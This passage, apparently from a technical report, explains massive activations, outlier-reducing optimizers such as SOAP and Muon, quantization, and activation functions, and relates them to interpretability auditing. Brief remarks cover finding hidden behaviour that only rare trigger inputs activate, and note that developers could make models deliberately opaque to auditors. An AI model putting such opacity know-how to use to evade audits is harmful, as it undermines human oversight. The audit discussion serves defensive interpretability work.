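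V-scale, too, did little harm to performance. In a billion-parameter model, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 22.84 without V-scale and 22.83 with it. Accuracy rose on some benchmarks (from 51.4% to 56.3% on BoolQ's yes/no questions) and fell slightly on others.

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Limiting the mixing would explain why heads need a default token, the bias account describes what that token supplies, and the gradient account explains why its vector grows so long. Qiu and colleagues' proposal that large coordinates rescale the others describes what normalization then does to that vector.

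### How training chooses the coordinates and sets their size

None of these uses requires the large values to fall on single coordinates. A very long vector in any fixed direction would also be nearly constant after RMSNorm, and it could attract attention and would damp gradients just as well. McClendon and colleagues studied how particular coordinates come to hold the large values, both in models they trained and in the Pythia models, which have public checkpoints from throughout training.

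Which coordinates grow largest is mostly random. In three versions of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained with different seeds, the three largest at the sink token were coordinates 357, 130 and 966 in the first version, 110, 345 and 27 in the second, and 424, 584 and 216 in the third. The largest coordinates settle early in training. In the first version, the final top three were already the three largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000, and they remained so.

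The size of massive activations depends on weight decay, which shrinks every weight at each step by a small fraction equal to the learning rate times a coefficient $\lambda$. McClendon and colleagues continued training a 51-million-parameter model from near the peak of its activations, with and without weight decay. At a constant learning rate, the median activation at the sink token fell by 11% with decay and kept rising without it. The largest activation was noisier and levelled off instead of falling.

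They also varied $\lambda$ from 0.05 to 0.4. The peak size of the massive activation was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much decay halved the peak. They explain this as a balance:

1. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the coordinate, and assume that the activation's size $m$ is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$.
2. AdamW's updates lengthen $w$, while decay shortens it at a rate proportional to $\lambda\lVert w\rVert$.
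3. Suppose the push from the updates weakens as $1/m$. Growth stops when $1/m$ is proportional to $\lambda m$, which gives $m\propto\lambda^{-1/2}$.

The researchers chose the $1/m$ in the last step to fit the measured peaks, so the peaks can't also confirm it. But if the push weakens as $1/\lVert w\rVert$, $\lVert w\rVert$ should also grow as the square root of training time while decay is negligible, and it did. The balance fails after the peak, when the activation shrank although $\lVert w\rVert$ rose from 10.8 to 11.5. McClendon and colleagues don't explain this decline.

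One study tested weight decay only in a 51-million-parameter model, but the other found a consistent result at 7 billion parameters, where removing decay more than tripled the spike and raised perplexity from 10.1 to 10.4. A developer could try stronger decay to limit massive activations, but neither study measured how much that would reduce the model's capability.

Adam's separate scaling of each weight makes it axis-dependent and also helps explain how it can keep a few coordinates large. In the Pythia model, the raw gradient pushed the weights behind the large coordinates to grow at a relative rate of about 0.0001, too slow to offset the decay coefficient of 0.01. AdamW's scaling amplifies small, consistent pushes. After scaling, the push exceeded the decay for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for randomly chosen ones. The push was similar for large coordinates that later collapsed,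 so it doesn't explain which ones survive.

As training continued, the sink token's squared length became concentrated in fewer coordinates, with the top three's share rising from 0.55 at step 16,000 to 0.99 at step 143,000. At step 16,000, these three coordinates were partly redundant. Zeroing any one of them throughout the network lowered the average attention to the sink by at most 0.015, while zeroing all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

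### Recognizing one in an audit

An auditor who finds a coordinate with a value in the thousands can first check which tokens it occurs at. If the value appears only at the first token or at delimiters, and stays about the same across unrelated texts, it is probably a massive activation. Within one training run, massive activations occur at the same coordinates across inputs, but those coordinates can't be used to predict which coordinates will have them in a run with another seed.

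Replacing massive activations with their averages is a better test than zeroing them, because it keeps their constant effect and removes only what varies with the text. If the model's behaviour doesn't change after this replacement, the auditor can describe the coordinate as part of a mechanism for attention. Zeroing all the massive activations can break the model even if they hold nothing essential about the text, and zeroing one may have little effect even if it has a function, because others compensate.

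Attention weights can also mislead. In a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives the first token almost 80% of its attention, but a head takes little from a token with a very short value vector. Multiplying each token's attention weight by the length of its value vector better shows how much the head takes from it. Sun, Chen and colleagues suggest that explicit biases could make attention patterns easier to interpret, since heads would no longer need to use real tokens as sinks. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* adds that massive activations necessarily make a layer's representations look compressed, so an auditor shouldn't take low diversity in the middle layers as a sign that the other tokens carry little information.

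The largest value in Llama 2 7B varied between texts with a standard deviation of about 5% of its mean, and the averaging test showed that this variation contributes almost nothing to average performance. But a signal that affected behaviour only on rare inputs would also barely change the average. This limit matters more for auditing than for compression, and an auditor looking for hidden behaviour would have to repeat the replacement on the inputs suspected of triggering it.

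## Optimizers and settings that reduce outliers

Gated attention and the Outlier Protected block reduce large values by changing a model's architecture. Developers can also keep the architecture and change how training updates the weights. The smallest change is to adjust Adam's settings. A larger one is to replace Adam with an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole.

### Adam's learning rate and epsilon

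Lowering the learning rate is the simplest change. He et al. found that it reduced outliers in several block designs, and that lowering the peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 didn't slow training in those tests. The pattern also holds for optimizers other than Adam. When Vlassis et al. trained 760-million-parameter models with six optimizers, the max-to-median ratio rose with the learning rate for all of them.

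To find the reason, He and colleagues split each step's change in kurtosis into a part proportional to the learning rate and parts proportional to its higher powers. The higher-power parts contributed most to the rise in kurtosis. Lowering the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 makes the first part about 3 times smaller and a part proportional to the square about 11 times smaller. Outliers therefore result partly from taking large steps.

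The second setting is $\varepsilon$, the constant in Adam's denominator, which is usually $10^{-8}$. A larger value limits how much Adam can amplify small gradients. Suppose two weights have steady gradients of $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-8}$, both move by about the learning rate $\eta$ per step. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-5}$, the first moves by $0.91\eta$ and the second by only $0.09\eta$. If $\varepsilon$ were far larger than every gradient, Adam would behave like SGD with momentum.

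He and colleagues raised $\varepsilon$ to $10^{-5}$ in their 7-billion-parameter pre-norm model. This brought peak kurtosis below 10, as the Outlier Protected block had done, but it slowed training significantly, which the block had not. They did very little tuning at this size, so an intermediate value might slow training less.

In the 125-million-parameter models, the same change had nearly the opposite effect. Perplexity improved slightly, from 15.40 to 15.19, while kurtosis fell only from 61.4 to 43.6. A value of $\varepsilon$ that works in a small model therefore may not work in a large one.

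*TWEO* adds a term to the training loss that suppresses extreme activations, without changing the architecture. This reduced the largest activations from over 10,000 to under 20. Models could then be trained entirely in an 8-bit format, with performance comparable to 16-bit training and 36% higher throughput. Such a term limits how large a coordinate can grow, but it doesn't necessarily make the coordinate's axis less distinct from other directions.

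### How Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use whole matrices

Adam treats a weight matrix as a list of unrelated numbers. Shampoo, SOAP and Muon use the fact that its rows and columns correspond to output and input coordinates. Let $G$ be the gradient for one weight matrix. Shampoo computes its step in two stages:

1. It accumulates $L = \sum GG^\top$ and $R = \sum G^\top G$ over training. These matrices record the output and input directions in which gradients tend to be large.
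2. It steps along $L^{-1/4}\,G\,R^{-1/4}$, which shrinks the gradient in directions where it is usually large and enlarges it where it is usually small.

SOAP uses the same two matrices to choose axes for Adam:

1. It finds the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$, which form two sets of perpendicular axes, $Q_L$ and $Q_R$.
2. It rewrites the gradient in those axes as $Q_L^\top G\,Q_R$.
3. It runs Adam on the result.
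4. It rotates Adam's step back into the original axes.

Step 3 still scales each entry separately, but the axes now come from the gradients. Rotating the model rotates its gradients, and SOAP's axes rotate with them, so the model's own coordinates have no special role in the update.

Using AdaFactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam, in step 3 of this procedure gives an optimizer closely related to Shampoo. He et al. used this connection to separate the choice of axes from the choice of scaling rule. They trained 130-million-parameter pre-norm models with Adam and with AdaFactor, each in the standard axes and in the rotated ones. Rotation greatly reduced outliers with both rules.

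Muon doesn't keep running statistics like $L$ and $R$. It averages gradients into a momentum matrix $M$ and discards the information about how strong each direction is:

$$M_t = \beta M_{t-1} + G_t, \qquad M_t = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\,UV^\top.$$

The middle equation is the singular value decomposition. It describes a matrix as a set of input directions (the columns of $V$), an output direction for each (the columns of $U$), and the factor by which the matrix stretches each input direction (the singular values in $\Sigma$). Muon keeps the directions and replaces every nonzero singular value with 1.

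For example, let

$$M = \begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The gradient matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ has singular values 3, for the direction $(1,1)$, and 1, for the direction $(1,-1)$. Muon sets both singular values to 1, so its step is the identity matrix. Adam's first step keeps only the sign of each entry, which gives a matrix of four ones. That matrix maps $(1,-1)$ to zero, so Adam makes no change in that direction.

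Rotating the input and output axes by 45 degrees makes $M$ diagonal, with entries 3 and 1. Adam's step is then the identity matrix, and it remains the identity when converted back to the original axes, where Adam's step had been four ones. Muon's step is the identity in both cases. In general, Muon's step is $UV^\top = (MM^\top)^{-1/2}M$, which has the form that Singh's theory requires of an equivariant optimizer.

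Computing an exact decomposition at every step would be slow, so Muon approximates it with a few rounds of matrix multiplication, called Newton–Schulz iteration. The simplest form rescales $M$ so that no singular value exceeds 1, sets $X$ to the result, and repeatedly replaces $X$ by $\tfrac32X - \tfrac12XX^\top X$. This keeps the directions and moves every nonzero singular value towards 1. For example, 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Muon uses a faster variant.

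In practice, Muon reduces a model's bias toward its axes but doesn't eliminate it, because developers don't train every weight with Muon. *Survey of Optimizers* (Xu, 2026) explains that an update rule designed for dense hidden matrices doesn't necessarily suit an embedding table or a vector of normalization scales. Developers usually train these with AdamW, which still introduces that bias.

### SOAP under 8-bit rounding

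He et al. tested whether models with fewer outliers degrade less when quantized. They trained 125-million-parameter models on about 12 billion tokens, then rounded the weights and activations to 8 bits. In the table, "gated attention" refers to an earlier design than the one Qiu et al. studied, and the larger $\varepsilon$ is $10^{-5}$.

| Block | Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity before rounding | Perplexity after rounding |
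|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | AdamW | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 |
| Pre-norm | AdamW, larger ε | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 |
| Pre-norm | SOAP | 5.1 | 14.80 | 16.43 |
| Gated attention | AdamW | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 |
| Gated attention | AdamW, larger ε | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 |
| Gated attention | SOAP | 16.7 | 14.65 | 15.64 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 |
| Outlier Protected | AdamW, larger ε | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 |
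| Outlier Protected | SOAP | 1.2 | 14.71 | 14.87 |

SOAP was the only optimizer that made the standard pre-norm model usable in 8 bits. Combining it with the Outlier Protected block gave the lowest perplexity after rounding, only 0.16 higher than before. SOAP also had the lowest perplexity before rounding in every block, so at this scale removing outliers didn't make predictions worse. However, the comparison gave each optimizer the same number of steps, and a SOAP step takes more computation than an AdamW step.

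Models with similar kurtosis could still differ widely in how much their perplexity worsened. Perplexity rose by 2 points in the gated model, which had a kurtosis of 28.8, and by 47 points in a pre-norm model trained with more conservative settings, which had a kurtosis of 25.6.

### Outlier-Safe Pre-Training

Park and colleagues wanted a method that was practical at full scale, so they ruled out SOAP and Shampoo. On their hardware, Shampoo processed tokens at 75.5% of Adam's speed and needed about three times the memory. Compiling the training program took at least three hours with SOAP and two and a half minutes with Adam. Muon ran at 97.9% of Adam's speed and used a third less memory, since it stores only one running average per weight.

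Their method, Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, has three parts:

- Muon trains the matrices in the attention and MLP blocks.
- Each normalization layer learns one scale for the whole vector. Removing the learned scale altogether had caused trouble: one fixed value slowed early training and another made later training unstable.
- A learned square matrix follows the embedding table, and another precedes the unembedding.

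The third part, an added matrix, is needed because Adam still trains the embeddings. The embedding tables have a row for every token in the vocabulary, and using Muon on them lowered training speed by a further 6%. Muon's developers had also reported that embeddings converge better with Adam. But the embeddings start the residual stream, so any large coordinate that Adam creates in them would enter every layer. The added matrix can spread such a coordinate over many others. After training, developers can multiply the matrix into the embedding table, so the finished model runs on ordinary software.

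Park and colleagues tested the parts separately in 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens. The accuracies below are averages over ten benchmarks. The 4-bit columns show accuracy after rounding the weights, activations, and stored keys and values to 4 bits. For the last column, the MLP neurons were also rotated before rounding.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Accuracy, 16-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit | Accuracy, 4-bit with rotation |
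|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 | 41.5 | 26.8 | 26.9 |
| Muon for all matrices | 361 | 41.0 | 26.3 | 33.1 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575 | 41.5 | 29.0 | 38.4 |
| The same, with single-scale norm | 67 | 41.8 | 36.4 | 38.3 |
| The same, with embedding matrices only | 703 | 40.0 | 30.4 | 36.2 |
| All three parts | 0.04 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 38.9 |

The second and third rows show that training the embeddings with Adam instead of Muon more than quadrupled kurtosis, yet the model with the higher kurtosis kept more accuracy in 4 bits. With rotation, it came within half a point of the full method, although its kurtosis was about 40,000 times higher. The same rotation barely helped the Adam model. Muon must therefore have changed something that affects rounding but that kurtosis doesn't measure.

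With all three parts, kurtosis stayed close to zero over a full trillion-token run. When quantized to 4 bits, that model averaged 35.7% across the benchmarks, compared with 26.5% for an Adam-trained model of the same size and training length. Twelve open models of similar size scored between 26.2% and 29.3%, close to chance on several of the benchmarks. The full method slowed training by 2%.

The new model had no massive activations but still had attention sinks, like some models in Sun, Canziani and colleagues' experiments. In the Adam model, sink heads concentrated large query and key values in a few coordinates and gave most tokens negative scores. Sink heads in the new model spread the values over many coordinates and gave more balanced scores. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both patterns can produce a sink.

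This is the best evidence that a language model can train at a realistic length without outliers or a visible loss of capability. But it covers only one model size, far smaller than today's leading models, and includes no full comparison with SOAP or Shampoo.

### When Muon doesn't help

Vlassis and colleagues' results are less favourable to Muon. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters with six optimizers, and Muon had the lowest max-to-median ratio. At the largest size, it also had the best accuracy in 16 bits, at 69.2% against 67.9% for AdamW. But when they rounded models of equal loss to 4 bits, Muon's accuracy was 47.8%, compared with 62.5% for AdamW and 63.9% for Shampoo.

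They trace the collapse to how layers pass on errors introduced by earlier layers. For each layer, they compare the relative error at the input with the relative error it causes at the output, and call the ratio the gain. Linear layers trained with Muon had the highest gain, while those trained with AdamW and Shampoo had the lowest. Small differences in gain compound over dozens of layers, so a model with no large coordinates can still be fragile.

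The weakness largely disappeared when the researchers simulated 4-bit arithmetic throughout training. Muon then reached 67.1%, AdamW 66.8% and Shampoo 67.3%. The weights can evidently adapt to rounding if training includes it early enough.

Park and colleagues also found that Muon alone isn't enough. The score of their model with ordinary norms and embeddings fell from 41.5% to 29.0% when quantized to 4 bits. The two papers differ more on outliers: Muon had the smallest ones in Vlassis and colleagues' models, but kurtosis stayed above 1,500 in Park and colleagues'. Architecture may explain the difference. For example, Vlassis and colleagues' models normalize queries and keys, and He and colleagues saw kurtosis fall when they added that step to models trained with Adam.

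A correction has invalidated the comparison of Muon and Adam in *Advancing Model Refinement*. The paper had reported that, on six of eight benchmarks, models fine-tuned with Muon lost less accuracy at 4-bit precision than models fine-tuned with Adam. According to the correction notice, the training software had replaced both optimizers with AdamW.

Muon can also be a poor choice for fine-tuning a model that Adam pretrained. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B on mathematics. Accuracy on school-level problems was 57.4% with Muon and 61.7% with Adam. The gap disappeared when they trained only a small set of added weights, which suggests that Muon's updates had disrupted what the model had learned in pretraining. In small models pretrained with Muon, fine-tuning with Adam gave worse results than fine-tuning with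 Muon.

Estimates of Muon's benefit in pretraining vary too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that Muon reaches a given loss in about half as many steps as AdamW. Xu concludes in a survey that no optimizer offers a twofold gain in every setting, because rankings change with model size, batch size, the amount of data and the tuning budget.

*Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) finds that Muon is typically faster only early in training, and suggests switching to AdamW for the later stages. The switch would reintroduce a diagonal preconditioner, so a developer who wanted to avoid outliers would have to check whether they returned.

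### Rotating a finished model

Developers who only want to reduce the compute needed for arithmetic can rotate a trained model instead of changing how it is trained. *QuaRot* uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries differ only in sign, so they spread each input coordinate equally across the output coordinates. In four dimensions, one such rotation turns $(8,0,0,0)$ into $(4,4,4,4)$. Rounding to 6 or 8 bits then causes no loss of accuracy, and 4-bit models keep 99% of their accuracy on tasks without worked examples. SpinQuant, a later method, learns its rotations instead of drawing them at random.

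Park and colleagues applied both methods to Adam-trained and outlier-free models, so rotation can be compared with prevention. The table gives perplexity at 4-bit precision.

| Method after training | Adam | Outlier-Safe Pre-Training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 14,476 | 45.9 |
| *QuaRot* | 16.6 | 14.4 |
| SpinQuant | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Rotation repaired most of the damage in the Adam model. The outlier-free model was still better in every row, but after SpinQuant the difference was only 1.3. This gives developers interested in compression less reason to change how they train models.

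Rotation works less well inside the MLP blocks. If one neuron out of 10,000 has a value of 1,000 and the rest are small, a Hadamard rotation adds or subtracts 10 at every coordinate, which can still be much larger than the ordinary values. *SmoothRot* (2025) therefore scales down the neurons with the largest values before rotating, and scales up the matching weights to compensate. This reduced values above 1,000 to below 0.5 and closed 10–30% of the remaining gap between *QuaRot* and the unrounded model. *OffQ* (2026) still describes 4-bit rounding as unreliable with the best rotation methods.

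Developers can lower a model's kurtosis after training by rotating its weights, so low kurtosis in a released model is not evidence that its training avoided outliers. An auditor would need to know whether the developer rotated the weights before release.

### Large models trained with Muon

Chinese developers have already trained several large models with Muon, which they chose because it makes training more efficient. Qu and colleagues list Kimi K2 and K2.5, which have about a trillion parameters each, and GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.7. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* also lists GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4.

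These models may still have outliers, because in the usual recipe AdamW still trains the embeddings, the output matrix and the normalization scales. The model in Park and colleagues' third row divided its parameters between optimizers in a similar way, and its kurtosis was 87% as high as that of the Adam model. Kurtosis came close to zero only with additional changes to the norms and embeddings.

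### Flatter weights and denser activations

Changing the optimizer also affects the rest of the network. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW and Muon and compared their weight matrices by stable rank. If the singular values of a matrix are $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, the stable rank is

$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

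The measure equals 1 if the matrix acts in only one direction, and it equals the number of singular values if they are all the same. The average was 65.75 with AdamW and 114.72 with Muon. Muon's higher average is expected from its update rule, which changes all directions by the same amount at each step.

Flatter weights may also be one reason for Muon's high gain. As a matrix's stable rank rises, the factor by which it stretches a random error gets closer to the most it can stretch any input. Vlassis and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and it would have to account for Shampoo's low gain.

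Activations differed as well. Liu and colleagues measured their sparsity by

$$\frac{\lVert x\rVert_1}{\sqrt d\,\lVert x\rVert_2},$$

where $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the ordinary length. The ratio is 1 if all coordinates have the same size and falls to $1/\sqrt d$ if only one is nonzero. By this measure, AdamW's activations were much sparser than Muon's, especially at the inputs to the weight matrices.

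Liu and colleagues start from how each optimizer limits the size of a step. Muon limits how much a step can stretch any vector of a given length, and length doesn't depend on the choice of axes. Adam resembles sign descent, which limits the largest entry in the step. They argue that this second limit indirectly penalizes the sum of the absolute values of a layer's inputs, and such penalties are known to produce many values near zero. They tested the idea with optimizers derived from other limits on the step. Inputs were consistently sparser when the theory predicted this penalty on them, and the same was true of outputs.

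Qu and colleagues prove a related result for the simplest possible case, a single matrix $W$ that must map one input $x$ to one output $y$. Starting from zero, sign descent and a simplified version of Muon end at

$$W_{\text{sign}} = \frac{y\,\mathrm{sign}(x)^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_1}, \qquad W_{\text{Muon}} = \frac{y\,x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert_2^2}.$$

If $x = (3,1)$ and $y = 1$, sign descent produces the weights $(0.25, 0.25)$ and Muon produces $(0.3, 0.1)$. Both predict $y$ correctly, but Muon's weights point in the same direction as the input, while sign descent's point along a diagonal determined by the coordinate axes.

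Sparse activations could help an auditor by leaving fewer active coordinates to explain for each token. If so, replacing AdamW with Muon would remove outliers but make individual coordinates harder to read. However, we can't conclude this from the measure, because a few outliers also lower it. The earlier example vector, with 999 coordinates of size 1 and one of size 100, scores 0.33, the same as a vector in which 89% of the coordinates are exactly zero. Some of AdamW's apparent sparsity may therefore come from its outliers.

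Another comparison suggests that probes might work better on models trained with Muon. Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, trained linear decoders on each layer of language and image models. At nearly every layer, the decoders separated the correct answer from the alternatives by a wider margin in Muon-trained models. But these decoders predicted the model's own training targets, and the result might not carry over to what auditors usually probe for, such as whether the model represents a statement as false.

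Ruan and colleagues also found that the hidden states of models trained with Muon spread their variation over more directions. This makes the features more useful for new tasks, but it could give an auditor more directions to explain.

Removing outliers doesn't necessarily make a model easier to read. An equivariant optimizer prevents outliers by making the coordinates of the residual stream no different from other directions, but nothing then makes features line up with those coordinates. This matters most to an auditor who reads the stream one coordinate at a time. The neurons inside MLP blocks keep their special axes under any optimizer.

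## How activation functions shape neurons

The special axes of MLP neurons come from the activation function, so researchers have experimented with changing it. Some replace the usual functions with ones that treat every direction alike, to see which structure disappears. Others try to design a function that makes neurons easier to read.

### Elementwise and isotropic functions

An elementwise function applies the same one-number function to every coordinate. One example is tanh, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1:

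$$f_{\text{elem}}(x) = (\tanh x_1,\ \tanh x_2,\ \dots,\ \tanh x_n).$$

An isotropic function changes a vector's length and keeps its direction. The isotropic version of tanh is

$$f_{\text{iso}}(x) = \tanh(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}.$$

Elementwise tanh and isotropic tanh agree only on vectors that lie along an axis. Elementwise tanh turns $(3, 1)$ into $(0.995, 0.762)$, which increases its angle to the first axis from 18 to 37 degrees. Isotropic tanh gives $(0.945, 0.315)$, and the angle stays at 18 degrees.

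A rotation $R$ doesn't change a vector's length, so $f_{\text{iso}}(Rx) = R f_{\text{iso}}(x)$. The surrounding matrices can therefore absorb any rotation, as they can in the residual stream. With elementwise tanh, they can absorb only signed permutations, which are also the rotations that leave Adam's behavior unchanged. With ReLU, they can absorb only reorderings of the axes. *Equivariant geometric convolutions for emulation of dynamical systems* (2023) notes that designers of networks for physical simulation face the same obstacle.

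The choice of function also affects the gradients. Let $z$ be the function's input, $\hat z$ its direction and $g$ the gradient at the output. The gradient that passes back to $z$ is

$$\text{elementwise: } (1-\tanh^2 z_i)\,g_i \qquad\qquad \text{isotropic: } \alpha\, g + \beta\,(\hat z\cdot g)\,\hat z,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend only on the length of $z$. The elementwise function rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, so it bends the gradient in a way that depends on the axes. Training can therefore favour some axes even with SGD.

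### Bird's autoencoders

To test whether this happens, Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in the activation function. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an input into a short vector and then reconstructs the input from it. Each network took the 3,072 numbers of a small colour photograph from the CIFAR dataset and passed them through one or more layers of at most 32 neurons.

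Bird removed the other likely sources of special axes. The optimizer was SGD with momentum, which is rotation equivariant, and the initial weights were Gaussian. Bird trained the models on reconstruction rather than classification because a classifier has one output coordinate per category, which could also favour certain axes.

The main measurements came from the first compressed vector, before any activation function had acted on it. Clusters there must therefore have developed during training, through gradients from later in the network, rather than directly from tanh squashing values towards −1 and 1. To display the clusters, Bird selected the vectors within about 41 degrees of the plane through each pair of axes and projected them onto that plane. He then overlaid all the planes in one density map.

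With ordinary tanh, the vectors gathered into narrow beams over 125 passes through the data. Many beams lay along the axes, and others along diagonals or at angles in between. With isotropic tanh, the vectors mostly stayed in a smooth cloud. Deeper isotropic networks formed some clusters, but these had no consistent relation to the axes.

The number of vectors close enough to a plane to appear on the map rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 in the ordinary networks but stayed near 2,000 in the isotropic ones. Bird infers that the great majority of vectors had joined the beams, but the count may overstate how many did. In a layer of 18 neurons, a vector along one axis appears in all 17 planes that contain that axis, so 200,000 appearances could come from about 12,000 images.

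Bird repeated the comparison with Leaky-ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to 1% of their size. The ordinary version again produced clusters and the isotropic version didn't. But in the first compressed vector, the clusters usually lay along the diagonal on which all coordinates are equal, and rarely along an axis. Bird's explanation is that Leaky-ReLU leaves a vector unchanged only if every coordinate is positive. With 18 neurons, only one of $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ equal-sized regions meets this condition, and training seems to line the vectors up with that region. When he made Leaky-ReLU symmetric around zero, the clusters lay along the axes more often, as they had with tanh.

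A vector on the diagonal activates all 18 neurons equally, so no single neuron identifies it. An auditor couldn't have read this representation one neuron at a time, even though the activation function had made the axes special and the representation was organized around them.

### Reconstruction error and the limits of small networks

The isotropic networks usually reconstructed images better. When Bird standardized each pixel across the dataset, isotropic tanh had lower error than ordinary tanh on unseen CIFAR images at every width and depth. On raw images the two were often close, and ordinary tanh did best in one network with 32 neurons per layer. On handwritten digits, isotropic tanh did better in all but one of the standardized comparisons. Isotropic Leaky-ReLU did much better in every comparison.

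Bird suggests that clustering discards detail the network needs for reconstruction, but calls this evidence preliminary. The comparison can't isolate clustering as the cause, because the two functions also preserve different information. Elementwise tanh pushes every large coordinate close to −1 or 1, while isotropic tanh compresses only the vector's length and preserves its direction exactly. Reconstruction also rewards a network for keeping continuous detail, which may matter less in classification.

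These networks had no attention, normalization layers or residual stream. Bird identified the clusters by eye, and his maps can show faint clusters along the axes even for Gaussian data, though these are much weaker than the beams. He also didn't check what the clusters represented. The experiments are good evidence that an elementwise function is enough to organize a small network's representations around its axes. They don't show how strong the effect is in a language model, where Adam and the normalization layers also contribute.

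Isotropic functions could make auditing harder. Many interpretability tools rely on separate clusters, and Bird warns that a developer could use isotropic functions deliberately to make a model opaque. However, they would also let an auditor choose the axes after training. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, describes how to do this for a weight matrix $W$ between two isotropic layers:

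1. Take the singular value decomposition $W = R\Lambda Q^\top$, where $R$ and $Q$ are orthogonal and $\Lambda$ is diagonal.
2. Move $R$ forward through the next activation function, which is possible because $f(Rx) = Rf(x)$, and multiply it into the following matrix.
3. Move $Q^\top$ back through the previous activation function in the same way, and multiply it into the preceding matrix.
4. Rotate the bias vectors to match.

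Only $\Lambda$ remains between the two layers, so each neuron connects to exactly one neuron in the next layer. The network computes the same function as before. Doing this to every second matrix removes about half the weights of a deep network. An auditor could instead rotate the layer to axes found by independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent directions. The rotated layer would only be as readable as the directions the analysis found.

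### The softmax linear unit

Where Bird removed the special axes, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to strengthen them. Their models at Anthropic had used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is close to $x\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7x)$. GELU computes each neuron's output without regard to the others. The new function, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i\cdot\frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

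SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax, which is a positive share of a total of one. Large inputs take most of the total, so they suppress small ones. For example, SoLU turns $(4,1,4,1)$ into approximately $(2,0,2,0)$.

SoLU discourages superposition because it penalizes features spread over several neurons. Suppose a layer has eight neurons and a feature of strength 4. If the feature lies on one neuron, the input is $(4,0,0,0,0,0,0,0)$ and the output has length 3.5. If the feature is spread over four neurons, the input is $(2,2,2,2,0,0,0,0)$, which has the same length, but the output has length only 0.9. With GELU, the output lengths would be 4.0 and 3.9, so spreading the feature would make little difference.

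SoLU alone made neurons seem much more interpretable but lowered performance considerably. The models predicted text only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and the drop was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm immediately after SoLU removed this drop in models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters. Each one performed like an ordinary model between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, a difference in loss of about 0.01 nats in most cases. Training slowed by less than 1%. Benchmark scores were similar overall, though SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions.

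### The blinded ratings

To test readability, Elhage and colleagues rated 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. For each one, a rater spent one or two minutes looking at about 20 passages of text in which the neuron fired strongly. The rater marked the neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of the strongest firings.

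| Model | Ordinary activation function | SoLU with extra LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers (50 billion parameters) | 33% | 42% |

In the smaller models, the gain is about 15 neurons out of 60 at each of four sizes, which is too consistent to be chance. At 64 layers, the gain is only 5 neurons, from 20 to 25, which could easily be chance. The researchers don't know why the benefit shrank. Neurons in the largest model seemed to represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater might not recognize in two minutes. SoLU may also work less well in deep models.

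The extra LayerNorm contributed to the improvement. A 16-layer model that had it but kept the ordinary activation function scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model. The scores also depended on how strictly raters judged the neurons. One rater, who was less willing to ignore weak firings, accepted about 20% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons.

SoLU also helped the team explore layers they had barely understood, especially the first MLP layer. Neurons in early layers often recognized words that span several tokens, or words in a particular language, such as "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. One neuron in a middle layer fired on a number only when it was a count of people. Neurons in late layers often turned words back into tokens. For example, one fired on "st" and raised the probability of "rag", as in "stragglers".

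In a one-layer model, the researchers could check such descriptions against the weights, because each neuron affects the output directly. A neuron that fired on base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits, made mixed-case fragments more likely and common English words less likely. Most of the other descriptions rest on much quicker inspection.

### Features hidden by the extra LayerNorm

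Elhage and colleagues suspect that the LayerNorm restored performance partly by letting superposition back in. LayerNorm rescales every vector to the same length, so it reverses SoLU's penalty. In the earlier example, SoLU's outputs had lengths of 3.5 and 0.9, but after LayerNorm both have length 2.8. The sum in the softmax has no effect at all on what the model computes, because it divides every neuron's output by the same number:

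$$\mathrm{LN}(\mathrm{SoLU}(x)) = \mathrm{LN}(x\odot e^{x}).$$

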